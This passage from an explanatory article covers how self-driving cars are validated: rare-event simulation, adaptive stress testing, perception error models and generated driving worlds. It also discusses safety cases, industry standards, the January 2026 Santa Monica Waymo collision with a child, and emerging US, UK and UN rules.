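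Combining three stand-ins with different driving styles gave the right crash rate for all three cars tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer runs than plain simulation. Adjusting the combination to suit each car reduced the number further, to 43 to 46 times fewer than plain simulation. Yang and colleagues could check the crash rates only because they had also run plain simulation, which took 70 to 157 million runs per car. For a much rarer failure, plain simulation would take too many runs to provide that check.

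Long scenes are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every moment, and a 20-second overtaking manoeuvre in these tests had more than 1,400 variables. If the ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1 at each of 100 moments, the final weight can be anything from about 1/38,000 to 14,000, and a few runs with large weights may determine the whole estimate. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint of their article, note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which limits most such methods to short scenes with few road users. One remedy is to change other road users' behaviour only at critical moments, so that the ratio is exactly 1 at all others.

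### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system can fail, without estimating how often it fails overall. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph.

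At every step, Koren and colleagues' search program sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The program loses points for improbable choices. It loses many more if the run ends without a collision, and this penalty grows with the pedestrian's distance from the car. By trial and error, it learns to produce collisions that need as little improbable behaviour as possible. The car they tested ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the program found collisions that resulted from this.

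In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) noted that the search often finds crashes the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of it, and that it keeps finding similar ones. They therefore changed the scoring to count a crash only if the car had broken the RSS rules, and separately tried rewarding crashes that differed from earlier ones. With the RSS scoring, every crash found involved some improper response by the car. But RSS sometimes permits less caution than a careful driver would show, so this scoring may exclude some avoidable crashes.

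Lee also describes a version that compares two systems and looks for situations where only one fails. This suits software updates, because engineers can search for encounters that the old release handles and the new one does not. Such a search could in principle have exposed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release if its simulated encounters had included stopped school buses.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

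In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to create dangerous traffic. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), they drove real cars on an urban and a highway test track, surrounded by virtual vehicles trained to perform dangerous manoeuvres.

Such vehicles are hard to train because crashes are so rare in normal traffic that the learning program almost never gets a reward. The team's method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uncritical moments from each recorded run and joins the critical ones together. If only five of 1,000 moments mattered, the program learns from those five and links a crash to the decisions that led to it.

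The university reported that the method could reduce the test miles required by 99.99%. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which Liu co-wrote, reports a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. At that rate, a test that requires 275 million miles of ordinary driving would need only 2,750 to 275,000 miles. The gain evidently varies a lot with the task, since researchers including Feng found that testing for overtaking was reduced by a factor of only 27 to 46.

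A real car's cameras and lidar can't detect virtual vehicles, so its software presumably received their positions directly. If so, the track trials tested planning much more than perception. The results also depend on how realistically the virtual drivers make mistakes.

In TeraSim, an open-source simulator from the same group, engineers must give each hazard a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a driver might fail to brake when another vehicle is within 20 metres ahead and at least 5 m/s slower. The team adjusts the probabilities so that the simulated accident rate matches real statistics. This is a sensible check on the overall rate, but many different mixtures of mistakes could produce the same rate, and a car may handle some mixtures much better than others.

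The simulated traffic in TeraSim also reacts to hazards. A lane closure can cause queues and route changes that nobody scripted, so the simulator is well suited to finding rare combinations of common events. But a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described will appear only if it emerges from the kinds already described.

### Simulating perception errors

To include perception in a simulation, engineers can generate artificial sensor data and run the car's real perception software on it. But artificial images differ from real ones, so the software may make different mistakes. Engineers can instead use a perception error model, which takes facts about the simulated scene, such as an object's type and distance, and gives the probability that perception would detect the object. The simulator then draws a detection or a miss at random and passes it to the planner. The model describes how often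 errors happen, whereas the bounds used in safety proofs limit how large errors can be.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) combined a model of perception errors with importance sampling. They ran a camera detector on real traffic images and recorded which of 37,498 labelled objects it found. They then trained a small network to predict detection from each object's type, position and orientation and how much of it was hidden. The network captured some of the pattern of errors but left much unexplained. Given one detected object and one missed object, it gave the detected one a higher predicted chance of detection about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

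In their test, a simulated car follows another at 70 km/h (43 mph), starting 15 metres behind. The car in front stops abruptly, and the car behind must detect it and brake. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash. The adaptive method works in four steps:

1. Simulate 100 runs with roughly realistic detection errors.
2. Select the runs in which the cars came closest.
3. Adjust the detection probabilities at each distance so that such runs become more common.
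4. Repeat for ten rounds, then estimate the crash probability from 100 final runs, using the weights to correct for the adjustments.

| Sampling method | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic errors | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection at a flat 50% | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A sampler can produce many crashes and still give a useless estimate of how likely they are. The flat 50% rate made the detector miss the car ahead even at distances where a miss was harmless, so the resulting crashes were extremely improbable and had tiny weights. The estimate from this sampler was lower than the adaptive one by a factor of about 10²⁹. The adaptive sampler kept detection close to normal at safe distances and reduced it only where a miss could cause a crash.

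The adaptive estimate has a standard error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost as large as the estimate itself, and checking it by plain simulation would take hundreds of trillions of runs. The model also draws a fresh error for each frame, which is a more serious problem. If one vehicle in a million looked so odd that the detector missed it in every frame, the crash probability in this test would be at least one in a million, or 200 million times the estimate. The result is therefore very weak evidence about the safety of a real car, though it is good evidence for the sampling method.

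Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out false alarms, weather and time of day. In his 2026 slides, Ramamoorthy also asks whether the scenario is big enough. The braking test has a single requirement, to keep 2 metres away, while a left turn at a junction involves several rules about who has priority. He suggests using such calculations to find where perception errors are most dangerous, so that training can concentrate there.

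### Generated driving worlds

Newer simulators generate sensor data with a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will look as the car moves through it. Wayve's GAIA-1, for example, produces driving videos from video, text and the car's actions. Baidu has launched a model that simulates the road environment for its driverless taxis, according to The Straits Times.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model that generates both camera and lidar data. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated images as the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that the model learned from a huge and varied set of videos, not just from Waymo's own driving, and that further training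 taught it to produce lidar data.

This approach has an advantage over an error model because the car's own perception software can process the generated data. If an odd-looking vehicle confuses the software in every frame, the simulation can reproduce that mistake. Broad training may also let engineers create scenes that none of their cars has recorded.

But a world model that can generate a flooded road on request doesn't estimate how often roads flood, so its scenes lack the *p*(*x*) needed to calculate a failure rate. A generated flood may not have a definite depth, and then nobody can say whether the car was right to drive in. Sun and colleagues, who build a rival kind of simulator, write that generated worlds show more unrealistic behaviour and violations of physics the longer a simulation runs. Their criticism predates Waymo's model, which may do better, but The Decoder reports that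 Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and road is to recreate recorded journeys in simulation and compare what the software detects and does in each version. This works only for situations cars have already recorded. Developers can also compare predicted and actual rates of fairly common events. At its published rates, Waymo's fleet would have about 34 injury crashes in three months, so a simulator that predicted 17 would clearly be wrong. But a simulator could still predict the correct rate because its errors cancel out, for example if its pedestrians are too careful and its detector misses too many of them.

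### What a simulated failure rate can support

A car's overall failure rate has two parts:

overall rate = Σ (frequency of situation *k* × chance of failure in *k*) + rate of failures in situations nobody simulated.

Simulation mainly estimates the chance of failure in each listed situation. Engineers have to use road data to estimate how often each situation occurs, and an error in that frequency causes a proportional error in the estimated collision rate for that situation. If pedestrians step out from behind vans twice as often as the engineers assumed, the resulting collisions will also be twice as frequent as estimated.

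Unlisted situations can account for most of the overall crash rate. If a simulator predicts one serious crash per billion miles from all listed situations, and unlisted ones cause one per 100 million, the overall rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. Making the car ten times safer in every listed situation would cut the simulated rate by 90%, but the overall rate would fall only to 1.01 per 100 million miles.

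For the same reason, simulated miles can't replace real ones in the zero-failure formula, which requires a representative sample of real driving. According to The Decoder, Waymo's cars cover billions of miles in virtual worlds. Those miles can reveal many faults, but a billion simulated miles without a death would not show that the death rate on real roads is below three per billion miles.

Simulation is more reliable for comparing two releases in the same encounters than for predicting how often either will crash on real roads, because many of its errors affect both releases. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 10,000 simulated encounters. If the old release hits the pedestrian in 100 of them and the new one in 200, the new one is probably worse, regardless of how often pedestrians step out on real roads. The comparison can mislead if a flaw in the simulated images confuses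 only the new perception model. Engineers can check for this by staging some of the failed encounters on a test track with a dummy.

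## Safety cases and the standard a car must meet

Proofs, track tests, simulations and road statistics each cover only part of what can go wrong with a self-driving car. Someone still has to decide whether together they justify letting it drive. Developers set out the reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

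A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in central Phoenix". An argument divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they would be enough to establish it. Developers keep dividing until evidence, such as a test result or a proof, can directly support each of the smallest claims. They and their reviewers then search for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or show that the evidence does not support it. For example, a braking test on a dry road may be accurate, but ice defeats any claim that the car can always stop in the measured distance.

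A developer might claim that a car driving on lit streets at up to 35 mph "stops for pedestrians at night". This is too vague to test, so the developer might restate it to say that, at night, the car stops short of any pedestrian in its path whenever its brakes can physically stop it in time. Four smaller claims could support the restated claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
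| Perception detects the person at least 30 metres ahead, or as soon as the person comes into view | Night recordings, staged tests with dummies | Someone unlike the people in the tests |
| The forecast allows for the person entering the car's path | Replayed recordings, simulation | A forecast that depends on a wrong label |
| The planner then brakes in time | Proof under stated assumptions, simulation | Another rule that outranks stopping |
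| The brakes deliver 7 m/s² | Track tests, inspections | Ice, worn tyres |

The claim about the brakes is the easiest to support, because engineers can measure braking directly. The claim about detection is the weakest. Suppose the developer stages 3,000 night encounters with dummies and the car detects every one in time. By the zero-failure formula, the miss rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the fleet has to brake for 20,000 pedestrians a week at night, it could still miss up to 20 a week. This figure assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real encounters. If the team used 30 dummies 100 times each, the results are poor evidence about pedestrians who look different from those dummies, such as a woman pushing a bicycle.

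Doubts also accumulate. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 81% confident that all four are true.

The argument also has a gap. If a child runs out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead of a car doing 35 mph, the car can't stop in time, because it needs 17 metres. It could hit the child without violating the main claim, which covers only pedestrians for whom it can still stop. The safety case needs another branch claiming that the car slows down where people may be hidden. Testing the four existing claims won't reveal that this one is missing, even if they all hold.

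### What the standards ask for

Four industry standards cover different parts of this work. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011, deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or software that departs from its design. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous design and testing. The target at level D is for random hardware failures to cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. A driverless car has nobody on board to keep control, which raises its ratings.

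In Tempe, however, the radar, the lidar and the computer all worked. Uber's software forecast the wrong path because of how engineers had designed it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, in which nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse. The standard sorts situations into a grid, shown here with examples from earlier sections.

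| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a lit crosswalk | A freeway lane closed by widely spaced cones |
| Unknown | A strange costume whose wearer the car would avoid anyway | For Cruise before October 2023, a pedestrian trapped under the car |

Developers reduce the number of known hazardous situations by improving the car or keeping it out of them. They use simulation and test driving to find hazards they don't yet know about. Finally, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is hard because they can't count situations they haven't thought of. The Good–Turing method can estimate how often new situations will turn up, but only for the kind of driving the cars have already done.

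ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies the same thinking to machine learning. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for a learned component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking the component once it is in use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as a principal contributor, covers the safety case itself. It lists many topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also calls for measurements in service that would show when a claim is no longer true. For the night branch, one such measurement would be how often the car first detects a visible pedestrian at less than 30 metres.

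If a car hits a woman with a bicycle because its camera has failed, ISO 26262 applies. If the camera works but the software misjudges her, ISO 21448 applies, and if it misjudges her because the training data had few people like her, ISO/PAS 8800 applies too. UL 4600 covers the company's grounds for believing that the car would stop for her.

All four are voluntary under American federal law, though carmakers commonly write ISO 26262 into contracts with their suppliers. They also do not settle the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which engineers cannot look up.

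### Four measures of "safe enough"

The simplest standard is that the car should be safer than the average driver. Waymo's crash record on city streets already meets it for injuries. But a car can be safer overall and still be more dangerous to some people. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a given distance, and driverless cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%.

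The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making Britain's roads safer overall. That is a stricter standard than beating the average driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on the draft principles, reports that 56% of respondents to an earlier consultation favoured this standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and many respondents asked what "careful and competent" meant.

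The standard still has no exact definition. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Department for Transport instead proposes assessing behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the road. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade body techUK, supports choosing behaviours over numerical targets.

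Behaviours are easier to examine than a death rate, and examining them would catch a car that drives carelessly without crashing. But a fault as rare as the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses would almost certainly not show up in a 10,000-mile test drive, so the government is wrong to infer that if a vehicle shows the right behaviours, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers.

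American law and the new UN rules use a third measure, that the car should pose no unreasonable risk. This lets a regulator weigh how likely and serious a harm is against what it would take to prevent it. The measure is flexible enough for nearly any case, but that flexibility gives a developer little idea in advance of which risks will count as unreasonable. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that in the United States such judgements mostly come through investigations of defects and breaches of standards. It also complained that the careful-driver benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria.

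The last measure is whether the car obeys every traffic rule. But rules can conflict, and a sensible driver sometimes breaks one, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. Under the British Act, a car drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Once it has committed one, the government may suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

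| Case | Safer than average | Careful and competent | No unreasonable risk | Every rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a loading school bus without hitting anyone | No effect on the crash rate | Fails | Probably fails; Waymo filed a recall | Fails |
| Crossing a solid line on an empty road to pass a fallen tree | No effect | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Fewer deaths overall, more among pedestrians | Passes | Probably fails | Disputable | No answer |

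Britain's draft principles would address the last case. One of the ten, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, requires cars to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Another requires comparisons with human drivers to use data representative of Britain. That would limit the use of Waymo's American record, which the government cites as evidence that driverless cars can outperform the average driver.

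### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went round its front and crossed quickly from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She had minor injuries.

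Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy of a 14 mph impact. Waymo called this a demonstration of the system's safety benefit.

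If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. That may well have spared the girl a serious injury. But the model starts both drivers at 17 mph when the girl appears, so it can't be used to judge whether 17 mph was too fast.

Koopman's central criticism in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* is that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child was visible. He argues that a child coming out from between vehicles at school drop-off time is an ordinary event. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He adds that a careful driver might have taken another route.

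A short calculation supports him. For steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount. The car's braking took it from 17 mph to 6, so the same braking would have stopped it completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

So at 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl. The NTSB says the collision happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph one that the car had left about two seconds earlier.

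Slowing down would have helped a human driver even more. If the modelled driver needs one second to start braking and then brakes at 7 m/s², hitting the girl at 14 mph from a starting speed of 17 mph implies that she appeared about 9 metres ahead. From 13 mph, the same driver would stop in just over 8 metres and avoid hitting her, despite slower reactions. Both calculations assume that she would have crossed in the same way in front of a slower car.

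Koopman's contrast between a careful driver and a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit fits the facts less well than his other criticism, because this car was traveling 8 mph below the limit. It is unclear whether the lower speed was a precaution, because the car had recently turned a corner and may still have been speeding up. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

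NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". The agency noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It said the girl ran from behind one of the double-parked vehicles, whereas the NTSB's later account describes a queue at a stop sign. Either scene should have led a careful driver to expect children. NHTSA is also examining how the car behaved after the impact. The Waymo did better at that stage than Cruise's car in 2023, because it stayed where it was until a remote agent, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb.

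The four measures lead to different conclusions. One minor injury barely changes Waymo's average. On the public evidence, the car probably fell short of a careful and competent driver, who would have passed that queue more slowly. Covering 200 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes only 18 seconds longer, and a school's location and hours are known in advance. It is up to NHTSA to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The car was within the posted limit where it hit her, but California also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, so even obeying every rule, which sounds like the strictest measure, depends on a judgement about how careful the car should have been.

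### What the law requires

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules voted for two matching texts on automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, meet strict criteria for the credibility of their tests, monitor their cars in service and fit equipment that records safety data. The text quoted by the Department for Transport calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence.

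The rules mostly lack a numerical pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes an evidence-based argument instead of a single performance figure. Japan's delegate made the same point in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Much will therefore depend on how inspectors read the safety case. Guidance meant to make them read it consistently was still in draft this year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

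The two texts have different legal force. The first is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The official notice (United Nations, 2026) gives members six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The second falls under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require members to accept each other's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 agreement, voted for the second text. China is already drafting compulsory national standards that build on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

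The American vote does not by itself change anything on American roads. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and that a member that finds it can't do so tells the forum why. For now, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA steps in if it finds a breach or a defect. Those standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of them apply to new designs, particularly automated ones.

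American states decide who may drive on their roads, and California requires a permit for driverless cars. Its motor vehicle department can restrict a permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November. Under a state law passed in 2024, from July 2026 police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, since there is no driver to ticket. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must pass the order on to its cars within two minutes.

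Britain's scheme is stricter as written but not yet in operation. The government will have to authorise each vehicle or type of vehicle before it may drive itself, and specify where and in what circumstances it may do so. A named company must take general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. But the government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved the safety principles, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects them to reach Parliament in 2027.

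### Approval first or correction afterwards

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that requiring self-driving cars to pass a federal driving test before use would keep obviously unfit ones away from the public. He says the test would also give NHTSA a clear basis for a recall if a car that passed later made a mistake on the road that the test had checked for. He accepts that no road test can prove a car safe.

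Approval works best for hazards that somebody has listed. An examiner can stage 100 encounters with a school bus in a few days, and would quickly expose a car that often drives past. But nobody would have staged the Cruise collision. Approval also applies only to the car as it was when tested. Waymo introduced its school-bus fault in an update, so a certificate from a month earlier would have been accurate when issued but no help in catching the fault. The British Act and the UN rules deal with this by making companies responsible for safety throughout the car's life.

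Delaying approval also causes harm if driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because people are hurt each year in crashes that the cars would have avoided. The Department for Transport gives this as a reason for not setting a standard above the careful and competent driver.

Correcting faults after cars are deployed draws on evidence from real roads, which no examiner can match, but other road users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates. This approach also depends on the corrections working. NHTSA's November inquiry into school buses concerns a fault for which Waymo had already issued a recall. Koopman suggests a system like penalty points for human drivers, in which repeated violations would take a fleet off the road, or out of certain situations, before anyone is hurt. Britain's Act comes close to this by letting the government suspend an authorisation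 on suspicion while it investigates.

The most promising arrangement so far combines the two approaches by requiring a safety case before use and monitoring afterwards. Its main weakness is that the company writes the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants crash reports to include the miles driven and whether remote assistance was involved, so that a regulator could check the company's claims against what its cars do. For the night branch, the regulator would compare the promised detection distance with the distances in the fleet's logs after every update.
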